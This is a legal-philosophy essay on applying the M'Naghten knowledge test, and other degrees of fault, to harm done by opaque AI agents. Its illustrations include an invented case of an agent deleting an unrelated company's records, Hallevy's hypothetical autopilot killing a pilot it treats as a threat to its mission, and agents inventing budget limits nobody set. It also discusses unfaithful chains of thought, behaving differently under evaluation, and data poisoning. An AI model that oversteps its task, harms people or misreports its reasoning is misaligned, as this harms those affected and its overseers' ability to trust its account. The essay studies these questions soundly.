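# Whether the M'Naghten test of knowledge can assign responsibility for harm done by opaque AI systems

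## The M'Naghten test, degrees of fault and opaque AI systems

Criminal courts in England and Wales, and in many other common-law countries, use the M'Naghten test to decide whether a mental disorder excuses a person who has done what would otherwise be a crime. English judges set out the test in 1843. An accused person escapes conviction if a disease of the mind kept them from knowing what they were doing or from knowing that it was wrong.

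AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software, raise a similar question. When an agent destroys someone's data, it may or may not have had anything like knowledge of what it was doing, and nobody can simply look inside it and check. A court or legislature could still try to find out what the agent knew, or it could ask what the people and companies behind it knew. It could also set knowledge aside, and either ask whether those people and companies took enough care or make them pay even if nobody was at fault. Choosing among these options requires a fairly exact understanding of how the 1843 rule works for human defendants.

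### The case of 1843

On 20 January 1843 in London, Daniel M'Naghten, a Glasgow woodturner, shot Edward Drummond in the back, mistaking him for the Prime Minister, Sir Robert Peel. Drummond, who was Peel's private secretary, died five days later. M'Naghten had suffered from delusions for years. Shea (2001) writes in *M'Naghten Revisited* that he believed Catholic priests and Jesuits were following him everywhere, in a conspiracy that also included the police and the Tories.

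The trial took two days in early March. Medical witnesses told the jury that a delusion had deprived M'Naghten of self-control and of any perception of right and wrong. The House of Lords report *M'Naghten's Case* records that some of these witnesses had examined him, while others first saw him in court and based their opinions on the evidence they heard. No doctor contradicted them. Chief Justice Tindal told the jurors to decide whether M'Naghten had known that he was doing "a wrong or wicked act", and they found him not guilty on the ground of insanity. The state then detained him until his death some 22 years later.

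The verdict still caused an uproar. Queen Victoria wrote to Peel to ask why a law that might be perfect never worked when a case for it came up. The psychiatrist Rix (2016) reproduces her letter in *Towards a more just insanity defence*. The House of Lords debated the matter within days, then revived an old procedure for putting abstract questions of law to the judges and asked them five questions. Eleven judges answered jointly through Tindal on 19 June. The twelfth, Mr Justice Maule, answered separately and reluctantly. He complained that nobody had argued the questions before him and that they were not tied to particular facts. He also feared that the answers would "embarrass the administration of justice" once lawyers began to cite them in criminal trials, as they have done ever since.

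### The parts of the rule

Lawyers now call the joint answer to the second and third questions the M'Naghten test. Jurors must presume that every accused person is sane and has "a sufficient degree of reason to be responsible for his crimes". To rebut this presumption, the defence must show that at the time of the act the accused had "a defect of reason, from disease of the mind", and that because of this defect the accused either did not know "the nature and quality of the act" or did not know that it was wrong.

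The prosecution in a criminal trial normally has to prove everything beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, though only on the balance of probabilities (that it is more likely than not). The Law Commission's *Insanity and Automatism* (2012), a review by the public body that recommends reforms to English law, treated this reversal as a risk to the presumption of innocence. If the jurors cannot tell whether the defendant knew what he was doing, the insanity defence fails, although the prosecution must still prove whatever state of mind the offence requires.

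"Defect of reason" means that the power to reason was impaired, so a person who has that power but fails to use it does not qualify. The Law Commission gives the example of Clarke, a woman charged with theft whose depression had made her absent-minded. Such a lapse of concentration is not insanity in law, even when illness causes it. Her proper answer to the charge was that she never intended to steal.

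Courts have read "disease of the mind" very broadly. It covers any internal condition that impairs reason, memory or understanding, whether the cause is mental or physical and whether the effect lasts years or minutes. Judges have applied it to epilepsy and sleepwalking, and the Law Commission called some of the results ridiculous. A diabetic who loses control because of high blood sugar must plead insanity to rely on his condition.

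The nature limb concerns what the accused physically did and in what circumstances. In the 1917 case of a Canadian officer named Codère, the court rejected the argument that "quality" referred to the morality of the act. In 1984 Lord Diplock suggested that jurors would understand the limb better as "He did not know what he was doing." Kemp, an elderly man of good character, did not know what he was doing when he struck his wife with a hammer in the 1950s. His hardened arteries had congested the blood in his brain, and he struck her during a lapse of consciousness. He was not aware of having picked up the hammer, and afterwards he remembered nothing.

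The wrongness limb covers people who know what they are physically doing but do not know that it is wrong. In *Loake v Crown Prosecution Service* (2017), the judges imagined a man who repeatedly telephones his neighbour because he has the deluded belief that God has ordered him to, and that the calls are therefore lawful.

An accused who knew that the act was a crime cannot rely on this limb. A man named Windle gave his suicidal wife a fatal dose of a hundred aspirin and said on arrest that he supposed he would hang for it. He may have thought the act a kindness, but he knew it was a crime, and his defence failed. In *R v Keal* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the accused must have known neither that the act was against the law nor that it was wrong by the standards of ordinary reasonable people. The court also declined to excuse a man who knew his act was wrong but believed he had no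 choice.

Practice has been looser than that. Rix cites a study by the law professor Ronnie Mackay and colleagues of 100 psychiatric reports that relied on the wrongness limb. Of these, 68 referred to moral wrongness or did not specify a kind, and only 32 mentioned legal wrongness. Other countries have loosened the rule openly. Australian judges ask whether the accused could think with some composure about the reasons that make an act wrong in ordinary people's eyes, which requires much more than being able to say that it is wrong. So even when a psychiatrist testifies about a human defendant, there is no settled account of what it means to know that an act is wrong. In *The defence of insanity*, its page on a planned new reform project, the Law Commission confirms that the 1843 rules still apply and promises to start work when resources allow.

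Another of the 1843 answers, quoted less often, also bears on machines. The Lords had asked about a person who offends because of a delusion about the facts. The judges replied that, if he is otherwise sane, jurors should treat him as though the facts were as he believed. A man who kills because he wrongly believes that another is about to kill him goes unpunished, since killing in self-defence would have been lawful. A man who kills in revenge for an imaginary injury to his reputation is punished, because revenge would have been a crime even if the injury had been real.

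### A defence, and how it differs from mens rea

The M'Naghten test is a defence. It applies when someone has done a harmful act and the question is whether to convict them. It treats ignorance as an excuse, and it cannot establish anyone's guilt. An excuse also does not make the act permissible. Grainger (2025), in *The Fundamentals of the Insanity Defence*, gives the example of a man who attacks a stranger under the delusion that he is God's instrument of vengeance. A court would not blame the attacker, but a police officer who came upon the scene should still protect the stranger, who has done nothing to lose his right to safety.

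Philosophers of law disagree about what kind of defence insanity is. Andrew Simester, whose view Grainger defends, separates it from excuses such as duress. Someone who gives way to a death threat is a competent moral agent with an understandable reason, and others can judge whether an ordinary person would have done the same. Simester thinks an insane defendant is not subject to that kind of judgment, much as nobody needs to excuse a tiger for killing its keeper. Marcia Baron objects that this exempts too many people. She argues that older children are moral agents whom adults hold responsible but blame less, and that much the same is true of many people with mental illness. If Simester is right and AI systems are not moral agents, an AI system's ignorance on a particular occasion cannot excuse it, because the system, like the tiger, could not be blamed in the first place.

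On either view, the test deals only with the defendant. In 1843 that was enough, because M'Naghten had acted alone. A successful plea in the Crown Court leads to a special verdict, after which the judge may send the defendant to hospital, order supervision or discharge him. The verdict does not settle who else should answer for the harm or who should pay compensation. Civil courts decide compensation under different rules, and they often hold mentally disordered people to the same standard as everyone else.

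The test is also easy to confuse with mens rea, the state of mind that forms part of the definition of an offence. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in the US Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Kahler v. Kansas*, illustrated the difference with two killers. The first shoots a man, believing he is shooting a dog. The second knows he is shooting a man but believes that a dog has ordered him to do it. Both succeed under M'Naghten. The first hardly needs the insanity defence, since he never intended to kill a human being and so lacks the mens rea for murder. The second has the mens rea, and only the wrongness limb can help him. *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, from the UNC School of Government, explains that Kansas had in effect abolished that limb. Six of the nine justices held that the Constitution allowed it to.

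The English court in *Loake* reached the opposite conclusion. The defendant had sent her former husband a large number of text messages, and the Crown charged her with harassment, which a prosecutor can prove by showing that a reasonable person would have recognised the conduct as harassment. The Crown argued that because her actual state of mind was irrelevant to this charge, so was insanity. The barrister Bussey-Jones (2018) reports in *Insanity* that the judges rejected the argument, holding that insanity rests on "a broader base than mere absence of mens rea" and is open to a defendant whatever the offence. The nature limb, then, largely repeats what a denial of mens rea would achieve, and the test adds to that denial mostly through its wrongness limb.

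### The ladder of fault

Offences and civil claims differ in how much the accuser must prove about a person's state of mind. Lawyers usually rank these requirements from the most blameworthy state of mind down to none at all. Suppose a clerk destroys a stranger's files.

- Intention: destroying the stranger's files was the clerk's aim.
- Knowledge: the clerk wanted only to free up space, but knew that the files were the stranger's and that they would be lost.
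- Recklessness: the clerk saw that the files might be someone else's and went ahead anyway, without a good reason for taking the risk.
- Negligence: the risk never crossed the clerk's mind, but a reasonable clerk would have noticed it and checked.
- Strict liability: the clerk destroyed the files, and the accuser needs to prove nothing about intention, knowledge or care.

The top three degrees of fault require proof of what was actually in the clerk's mind. Recklessness is one of them because it requires awareness of a risk, even if the clerk hoped that nothing would come of it. For negligence, the court compares the clerk's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, and the clerk's actual thoughts may matter little. The offence in *Loake* works in a similar way, since the prosecutor can rely on constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to people because they ought to have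 had it.

A claim of ignorance is therefore a stronger defence at some degrees of fault than at others, as English law on drunkenness shows. According to the Law Commission, a defendant too drunk to form the state of mind that an offence requires cannot be guilty of it if its main mental element is intention, knowledge or dishonesty. They may still be guilty of a related offence that requires only recklessness or negligence, or no fault at all.

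### Why a large AI model is opaque

In an ordinary computer program, people write the rules. If a billing program deletes the wrong file, an engineer can search the code for the instruction responsible and read the condition that triggered it. A large AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, rather than written rules, and often has hundreds of billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights by repeated correction. The model produces an output, and the procedure measures how far it falls short of a target, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can write software and discuss contract law. Its developer can print out every weight, but no single weight stands for "this file belongs to the client", and the calculation that leads from an instruction to an act uses billions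 of weights at once.

An AI system is opaque in this sense when observers can see what it produces but cannot reliably tell why from its internal workings. This has little to do with secrecy, since a model would still be opaque if its company published all its weights. Interpretability researchers are trying to make models less opaque by working out what a model represents from its internal activity.

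Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, the chain of thought, is the nearest thing to a statement by the accused, but it can be inaccurate. The model generates it in the same way as any other output, and training that rewards good final results does not by itself make the reasoning an accurate account of how the model reached them. A chain of thought can leave out something that changed the outcome, or give a reason that made no difference. It can still be useful evidence, because on a long problem a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down the intermediate steps, and then the text is part of what produced the act.

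Human brains are opaque too, and the judges who developed the M'Naghten test never assumed that anyone would read one. In Kemp's case, the defence argued that hardened arteries were a bodily illness, which would become a disease of the mind only once brain cells began to degenerate. Mr Justice Devlin refused to let a verdict depend on such a doubtful medical borderline. He said the law was concerned with the mind in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever the condition of the brain. Jurors, with help from experts, infer what a person knew from the person's words and actions.

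So opacity alone does not rule out a test of knowledge. But jurors have a sound starting point in a human case that they would lack with an AI system. Their minds are of the same general kind as the defendant's, and they can rely on the presumption of sanity when the evidence runs out. It is unclear what they should assume about an AI system. Fluent writing about right and wrong is good evidence of moral understanding in an adult human, because fluency and understanding usually occur together in people. Jurors would have to find out, as part of their task, whether the same is true of a model trained on vast quantities of human writing.

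### An example: the wrong company's records

An invented case illustrates the choices. A bookkeeping firm, the deployer, uses an AI agent built on a model from another company, the developer. An employee tells the agent to delete the outdated records of a client, Penrow Glass. The agent searches the online storage its login can access and finds a folder of records belonging to Penrow Glazing, an unrelated company. It writes in its chain of thought that the folder belongs to the client, then deletes it. Penrow Glazing has no other copy.

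Strictly, the M'Naghten test does not apply here, because the agent has no disease of the mind and sane people confuse similar names every day. If the agent could have compared the companies' registration numbers and did not, it resembles Clarke, who had the power to reason but failed to use it. Anyone who applies the test to an AI system is using its two questions about knowledge without its medical conditions.

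The nature limb raises factual questions about whether the agent registered that its command would delete the folder rather than move it to an archive, that the deletion was permanent, and that the folder belonged to Penrow Glazing. The sentence in the chain of thought suggests that it had the owner wrong, but the written record would be the same in at least three cases. The agent may have misread the name. It may have picked up signs of a different owner, in an address or a letterhead, and written the convenient sentence anyway. Or the sentence may have had no influence, and the agent would have deleted the folder whatever it had written about ownership. If the agent were a person, the misreading would be negligence at most, whereas going ahead despite the signs would be recklessness or worse.

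The wrongness limb concerns whether the agent knew that it was wrong to delete these records. If asked afterwards whether it is acceptable to destroy a stranger's files, the model would very probably answer no, but that would not settle whether it knew that deleting these particular records was wrong. The judges in 1843 thought it more accurate to ask about "the very act" with which the accused was charged than about right and wrong in general. Similarly, in a 1994 judgment that Rix quotes, the Supreme Court of Canada required an ability to apply knowledge of right and wrong rationally to the particular act.

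The two limbs also overlap. If the agent really did treat the folder as the client's, the deletion was not wrong on the facts as the agent had them, because the client's bookkeeper had ordered it. The 1843 answer about delusions gives the same result, because the agent did exactly what it was told to do if it is judged as though its mistake were true. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the sentence about ownership accurately reported what drove the deletion.

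Suppose the agent was completely ignorant, and a court accepted this. The employee who typed the instruction had never heard of Penrow Glazing, and the developer had never heard of either company. If the court considered only what each of them actually knew about the records, nobody would be held responsible for Penrow Glazing's loss of them.

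## The case for testing what the AI system itself knew

No human in the Penrow Glazing case knew whose records were in the folder, but the agent may have. Some legal scholars therefore want to test the agent's own knowledge. Courts have always judged knowledge by outward criteria, which on this view an AI system can also meet, so these scholars need not claim that the agent is conscious or resembles a person.

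### Inferring knowledge from conduct

If police find a man with stolen goods shortly after a burglary and he has no credible explanation, a jury may infer that he knew they were stolen. The Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires English courts to decide what a defendant intended or foresaw by drawing proper inferences from all the evidence. Windle's remark about hanging was likewise evidence from which a court could infer what he knew.

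Philosophers who hold functional accounts of belief deny that conduct is only a clue to knowledge hidden inside the person. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued that a system has beliefs if others can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a method he called the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer does better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by trying to trace its circuits. For Dennett, if this method works well across a wide range of situations, that is enough to make it true that the computer believes its queen is in danger.

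Dispositional accounts lead to much the same conclusion. They hold that believing the ice is thin means being disposed to keep off it, to warn other people, and to be surprised when it holds a lorry. Roughly, such a belief is knowledge if it is also true and rests on good grounds. The bookkeeping agent would then know that the folder belonged to Penrow Glazing if it tended to act accordingly, for example by naming the right owner when asked and not billing the client for storing the folder.

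If this is correct, opacity matters much less than it first seemed. A court would need a good record of the agent's behaviour rather than a way to read billions of weights, and an agent's logs are often more complete than the records a human defendant leaves. Investigators can also rerun the agent in altered circumstances, which they can't do with a human.

But an agent's dispositions may conflict. A model might name the owner correctly when asked directly, yet take no account of ownership when it carries out a deletion. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who defends a dispositional account of belief, accepts that people with mixed dispositions can be in between believing something and not believing it. A court still has to reach a verdict in such cases. The M'Naghten test also concerns the very act charged, so the agent's dispositions at the moment of deletion matter most, and the original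 record contains only one instance of them.

Other critics reject the whole approach because AI systems are not conscious. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, an essay on robots and criminal law, treats consciousness as a precondition for liability and concludes that robots will remain legally and morally irresponsible for the foreseeable future. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, answers a related argument by saying that most legal systems do not require offenders to feel in control of their actions and instead judge conduct by how it appears from outside. That describes the law accurately, but it may not do much to answer the critics, because legislators had no reason to make consciousness an explicit requirement when every defendant they had in mind was human.

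### Hallevy's three models

The Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known defender of criminal liability for AI systems. His paper *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposes three models of liability, which courts could apply separately or together. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) sets out Hallevy's examples.

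- Perpetration via another: a programmer writes software that makes a robot burn down a factory at night. The robot is an innocent agent, a mere instrument like a burglar's screwdriver, and the programmer is guilty of arson.
- Natural probable consequence: an automatic pilot treats the human pilot's attempt to turn back from a storm as a threat to the mission, and kills him. The programmer intended no harm, but is liable for negligence if a reasonable programmer would have foreseen such a result. A programmer who sends an AI system to rob a bank is also liable if it kills someone who resists, even for an offence that normally requires knowledge or intent.
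- Direct liability: the AI system itself performs the prohibited act with the required state of mind, so the system is guilty. Its guilt does not replace that of any human involved.

The direct liability model depends on a very undemanding definition of knowledge. Hallevy (2018), in *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu*, the Turkish translation of the 2010 article, defines it as receiving factual data through the senses and understanding them. Cameras and microphones receive the data, and a processor analyses them in a way Hallevy considers not very different from a brain's. He thinks nothing else is necessary. Creativity is irrelevant, and emotions matter only for the few offences that include one, such as hate crimes. A spider can act but cannot form a guilty mind, and a parrot that repeats an insult cannot commit libel. But in his view, an AI system that satisfies both the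 external and the mental elements of an offence has no claim to be exempt.

Hallevy developed the argument in a later book, which Giannini describes in detail. His example is a robot guard that detects a movement, asks the intruder to identify himself, and compares the face, voice and answer with its stored records, as a human guard would. Courts already presume that a person who acts while foreseeing a result as very probable intends that result. Hallevy thinks this presumption can apply to software as well, because a chess program can calculate that a move will probably win and choose the move for that reason.

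He also proposes a test for negligence. The court would ask whether the system was unaware of some fact, whether it had the general capability to become aware of it, and whether a reasonable person could have been aware of it. Computer scientists would give expert evidence on how the system's learning had led to the mistake.

Hallevy (2015) is less enthusiastic about holding machines criminally liable than his critics sometimes suggest. In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, he calls such liability an "odd and weird consequence" that is inevitable unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law, and he adds that perhaps it should not exist, at least yet. So the book can also be read as a warning that those definitions are too loose.

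They probably are, at least as he interprets them. A security camera that sounds an alarm when it matches a face receives and processes data, but few people would say that it knows a burglar is in the building. The word "understanding" has to exclude the camera, and Hallevy does not explain how it would. A functional account does better, because the camera's match affects only one alarm, whereas a guard who knows about a burglar can use that fact in indefinitely many ways, such as locking a door or lying about where the safe is.

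Hallevy's opening example shows what can happen without such a restriction. In 1981 a robot in a Japanese factory killed a worker. According to the article, the robot had wrongly identified him as a threat to its mission and calculated that pushing him into a nearby machine was the most efficient way to remove the threat. Industrial robots of that period repeated programmed movements, so this one almost certainly could not have made such a judgment. Claims about what a machine knew, when inferred from its conduct, need to be tested against simpler explanations of that conduct.

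### Abbott and Sarch on crimes without a culpable human

Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts from a real program called Random Darknet Shopper. Artists gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something at random from an online marketplace and had the purchases sent to a Swiss gallery. In 2015 police seized the program and its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

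The humans in that case were easy to identify, so Abbott and Sarch alter the facts. In their version, volunteers around the world write a program to buy necessities for student rooms, and it learns from users to shop on other websites and to interpret "necessities" more broadly. It then buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch call cases like this Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability.

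One objection to punishing AI systems is that only a being capable of guilt can properly be punished. There are three possible responses. A court could borrow the rule that makes employers answer for their employees, and attribute a human's state of mind to the AI system, as courts do with companies. This doesn't help if every human involved is innocent. A legislature could instead create strict liability offences for AI systems, which would require no guilty mind. Or a court could look for a guilty mind in the system itself.

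For that third option, Abbott and Sarch rely on a thin notion of culpability. They argue that criminal law requires people only to avoid acting in ways that show insufficient regard for interests the law protects, whether or not they feel respect for others. As Giannini explains their reasoning, a company can show insufficient regard because it has procedures for gathering information, reasoning and deciding. AI systems also have such procedures, so the law could treat their conduct the same way. Abbott and Sarch are discussing a legal category, which can differ from moral blame, and do not claim that AI systems are morally responsible.

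A court that used the thin notion of culpability would still have to find out what information the agent had and whether it affected what the agent did. Deleting a stranger's records shows disregard for the stranger only if the agent had some sign that the records were not its client's. If it had no such sign, the same command shows nothing worse than obedience.

Giannini has a different doubt. Most theorists hold that a responsible agent must have a general ability to recognise good reasons and respond to them. Writing in the early 2020s, she concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked this ability. AI agents can now work through long tasks and revise their plans when someone points out a problem, which is at least the outward behaviour of responding to reasons. She and the functionalists disagree about whether that behaviour is enough.

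Abbott and Sarch make a coherent case for punishing AI systems but recommend against it. They accept that punishment might deter others and express society's condemnation of the harm. But it would require radical changes to the law and could confuse people about what punishment is for. It might also hurt innocent owners or developers, and AI systems that the law can punish may start to acquire legal rights. They think that modest changes to the criminal law for humans, together with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

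### Measuring functional intentionality

To judge AI systems by their behaviour, courts or regulators need an agreed method. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose one, the Functional Intentionality Test, in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. Evaluators would give a system planning problems, tasks using several tools, and deliberate interruptions, then score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions.

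| Dimension | What evaluators look for | Behaviour that scores 0 | Behaviour that scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A stable goal | Purely reactive | Robust goals that carry over between contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipation of consequences | No anticipation | Reliable forecasts of several possible futures |
| Volition | Actions the system starts itself | Acts only when prompted | Sustained self-direction |
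| Temporal commitment | Persistence over time | Abandons tasks immediately | Keeps to plans despite deliberate disruption |
| Coherence | Agreement between reasons and actions | Contradictory reasoning | Consistent reasoning in every context |

The overall score is the plain average of the five. A system that scores below 1.0 is at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 begin at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an AI system that drafts contracts and revises them over several rounds with little supervision. They give it about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. They would then require a lawyer to approve the important clauses and would limit the changes the system can make by itself.

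The test is still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would give the same system similar scores. A system might also behave differently under evaluation than in use. The equal weighting is awkward for judging guilt, because in criminal law foresight of harm often separates a culpable act from an accident. A system with no foresight could score 4 on everything else and still average 3.2, which is level 3.

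Chiappetta and Mahari want higher scores on their test to lead to closer human oversight. They did not design it to produce verdicts, and they accept that AI systems cannot bear legal duties. The test describes a system's general tendencies, so it might help to show whether an agent is the kind of system that could foresee the loss of a client's data, but not whether it foresaw the loss of a particular folder.

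### What lay people ascribe to AI systems

Jurors would have to apply any test of an AI system's knowledge, so it matters whether the idea makes sense to ordinary people. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), the philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 participants a story in which an agent knowingly took a risk of substantial harm. Depending on the version, the agent was a human, a group or an AI-driven robot, and the outcome was bad or neutral. Participants judged how wrong the action was, how much blame the agent deserved, and what the agent had known and wanted.

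The answers were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely, as they do when they say a car "doesn't want" to start. So they let participants say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, but participants mostly rejected that option. The one surprise was that participants blamed the robot less when the outcome was bad than when it was neutral. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense that blaming a machine for real harm is dangerous, because the humans responsible could then escape blame.

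Another of their experiments supports that worry. They told 347 participants about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. When it was more sophisticated, participants were more willing to say that it knew of the risk, and they shifted more of the blame from the human user to the system.

These results make it hard to argue that jurors would find the question absurd. They do not show that jurors would answer it correctly, because the stories described an agent that knowingly took the risk, and in a trial that would be the point in dispute. If the evidence made an AI system look clever, a company might also benefit from having jurors consider the system's guilt at all.

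### Disease of the mind, infancy and the presumption of sanity

The argument so far uses only M'Naghten's questions about knowledge. The test's medical requirements are harder to apply to AI systems. Hallevy asked in a 2010 article whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity, and whether one infected by a virus could plead something like coercion or intoxication. The chapter on defences in his 2015 book divides them into those that concern the offender, such as infancy and insanity, and those that concern the situation, such as self-defence.

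Giannini considers several candidates for a disease of the mind in an AI system. One is a virus. If a virus caused a factory robot to mistake a worker's head for a component and crush it, the robot would have failed to know the nature of its act because of something like a disease. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in a model's training data. The model might learn, for instance, that every picture containing a small white box shows a dog. Or an attacker may leave the model unchanged but alter its input, too slightly for humans to notice, so that the model misclassifies it.

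Altered inputs and poisoned training data would be hard to classify under English law, which distinguishes internal from external causes. A diabetic's high blood sugar counts as a disease of the mind, but the effects of injected insulin do not, because the injection is external. An altered input seems external in the same way. Poisoned training data come from outside too, but by the time the model acts they have helped to set its weights, and everything else in the weights also came from training. The distinction depends on a person having a constitution of their own, which outside causes disturb. It is unclear what the equivalent would be in a model.

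In a related argument, Giannini says that the law regards insane offenders as people who had certain capacities and lost them to illness. Someone who believes that AI systems never had the capacity for crime must therefore also say that they cannot be insane. A defender could reply that engineers can judge a model's health against how it performed before a virus or poisoned data damaged it. This standard works reasonably well when an attacker has damaged a sound model, but it does not cover errors that the model has made since it was first trained, which may be more common.

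The wrongness limb would rarely excuse a model that could state the relevant law and had connected it to the act, because English courts do not excuse a defendant who knew that the act was illegal. Giannini expects AI systems to do better on legal rules than on moral ones, and imagines systems that are both very law-abiding and very immoral. She reports that the legal scholars Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor compare AI systems to "partial psychopaths", who can plan and weigh the risk of punishment but lack moral understanding. Lagioia and Sartor regard those abilities as enough for criminal responsibility.

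The infancy defence may fit AI systems better than the insanity defence, and Giannini prefers it. Italy and Germany do not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, and the traditional common law rule protected those under seven. The defence requires neither a disease nor an earlier healthy state. It usually moves the case to another branch of law, and any adult accomplice remains liable. But courts could once convict an older child on proof that the child knew right from wrong, and Hallevy observes that most AI algorithms can already distinguish what is permitted from what is forbidden. If that ability is the criterion, a capable model does not qualify for the defence.

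The comparison with children has other weaknesses. A child has one or two obvious adults who could answer for it, but Mihailis Diamantis and his co-authors point out that large, dispersed teams build the most important algorithms. Children's abilities develop more or less together, so age is a rough guide to all of them, but a model may draft a competent contract and then confuse two similar company names. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, argue that advanced robots differ from both young children and severely ill people because robots could explain their choices and change their future decisions in response to criticism.

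For adult humans, the presumption of sanity rests on long experience that nearly all of them can reason about what they do. We have no comparable experience with a model released last month. One could argue for keeping the presumption anyway, because the developer has the logs and the means of testing, and should have to produce the evidence if it wants to show that its system was incapable of knowing. That is a sensible way to allocate the burden of proof, but it has little to do with sanity. It would be more honest to require evidence of each system's capacities, from tests like those Chiappetta and Mahari propose. That evidence would show only that the system was capable of the relevant knowledge. Where the offence requires knowledge, the prosecution would still have to prove that the system had it.

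### A verdict without a punishment

Even if a court overcame all these difficulties and convicted an AI system, the system would have no money for a fine, and prison would mean nothing to it. According to Giannini, Hallevy concedes that retribution and deterrence are useless against machines, but he thinks that two other aims of punishment still apply. Retraining could rehabilitate a system, and shutting it down would incapacitate it. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman answers that neither requires a criminal court, since a regulator can recall a product or revoke a licence. Chesterman would treat a machine's violations as errors to be debugged rather than punished.

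This is a serious problem for a M'Naghten test in particular. For a human defendant, a conviction and a special verdict can have very different consequences. An AI system would face retraining or withdrawal in either case, because a system that destroys files without knowing what it is doing is at least as dangerous as one that knows. The court would have to work out what the system knew, even though the answer would hardly affect the outcome.

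There are two main replies. The first is that AI systems could be fined if they one day control their own money, as some writers expect. The second is that punishment also communicates. Gless and Whalen-Bridge suggest that a formal hearing could assure victims that they had suffered a wrong and not merely bad luck, even if no punishment followed. They admit that the public might regard a trial without punishment as pointless or even a travesty, and that only empirical research could settle this. The second reply does give the knowledge test a purpose, since a victim may care a great deal whether the agent knew. But it would be as good a reason for a factual inquiry as for a criminal trial.

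### What the agent knew about the folder

Hallevy's definition of knowledge leads to opposite results in the Penrow Glazing case, depending on what a court takes "understanding" to require. The agent received and processed the name on the folder, which suggests that it knew whose records the folder held. But it then wrote that the folder belonged to the client, which suggests that it did not understand the data.

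On a functional account, the court would look at what else the agent did that day. Suppose it had also copied figures from the Penrow Glazing folder into the client's tax return and told the employee that the client's old records were gone. It would then have treated the folder as the client's in everything it did, including things that had nothing to do with justifying the deletion. The best interpretation is that it was mistaken about who owned the folder, and so did not know that it belonged to someone else. Under Hallevy's test it would probably still be negligent, because it could have compared the registration numbers, as a reasonable person would have done.

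The evidence might instead show that an hour earlier the agent had left the same folder out of the tax return, noting that it concerned a different company. That would be good evidence that the agent had the information and could use it. It would not be conclusive, because a human bookkeeper can also know something and overlook it an hour later. The court would want to know whether the information still affected the agent's behaviour when it gave the command to delete.

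Abbott and Sarch would call the case a Hard AI Crime only if no human was culpable, so a court would first have to examine the employee, the bookkeeping firm and the developer. If it cleared all of them and convicted the agent, the developer might retrain the model to check registration numbers. Penrow Glazing would still have to reconstruct its accounts, and the agent could not pay for the work.

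## The case for testing what people and companies knew

Convicting the bookkeeping agent could help only by making the developer and the bookkeeping firm more careful, since they have money and customers to lose. Many lawyers therefore want courts to start with the humans. They argue that an AI system knows nothing in the sense that blame requires, so courts should test only what the people who built and used it knew, and what their companies knew.

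M'Naghten's questions work differently when a court puts them to the people behind an AI agent. The defence must prove an insane defendant's ignorance as an excuse, whereas the prosecutor must often prove a sane manager's knowledge as part of the offence. The wrongness limb hardly matters, because any sane manager knows that it is wrong to destroy a stranger's records. The outcome depends almost entirely on the nature limb, that is, on whether anyone knew what the agent was going to do.

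### Arguments that machines have no minds

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a computer understands nothing. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rulebook to work out which characters to pass back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think he knows Chinese, yet he understands none of the exchange. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules can never amount to understanding. In his view, any meaning in the output comes from the people who made the system and those who read its replies, much as a road sign refers to a town only because people use it that way.

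On this view, the sentence in the agent's chain of thought about who owned the folder can be wrong without the agent holding a mistaken belief.

Another argument is that blaming someone partly means demanding that they recognise what they did and answer for it, which is pointless if nothing matters to them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a legal version of this argument in *Operational Agency*. They say a non-sentient system can perform a prohibited act, such as breaking into a protected computer, but cannot have the mens rea. Since the law also treats the system as property, nobody can sue or prosecute it.

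Functionalists would reply to Searle that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese. Courts are unlikely to settle that dispute and may not need to. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) hold humans responsible for what AI systems do, but call it misguided to begin by denying that machines can have intentions. Judges already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds.

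Gervais and Nay also tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts would treat as signs of purpose. In one experiment, an agent had to build a small web server while software went missing and settings became corrupted. In fifty trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In another experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licences and invented budget limits that nobody had given them.

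They still conclude that criminal punishment requires someone whom others can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way, and that AI systems do not qualify. This is a stronger reason to test what people knew than Searle's argument, because it would still hold if the agent turned out to know whose folder it was deleting. Someone gave the agent a login and permission to delete files, and a court can punish that person.

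### Tracing human intentions through machine learning

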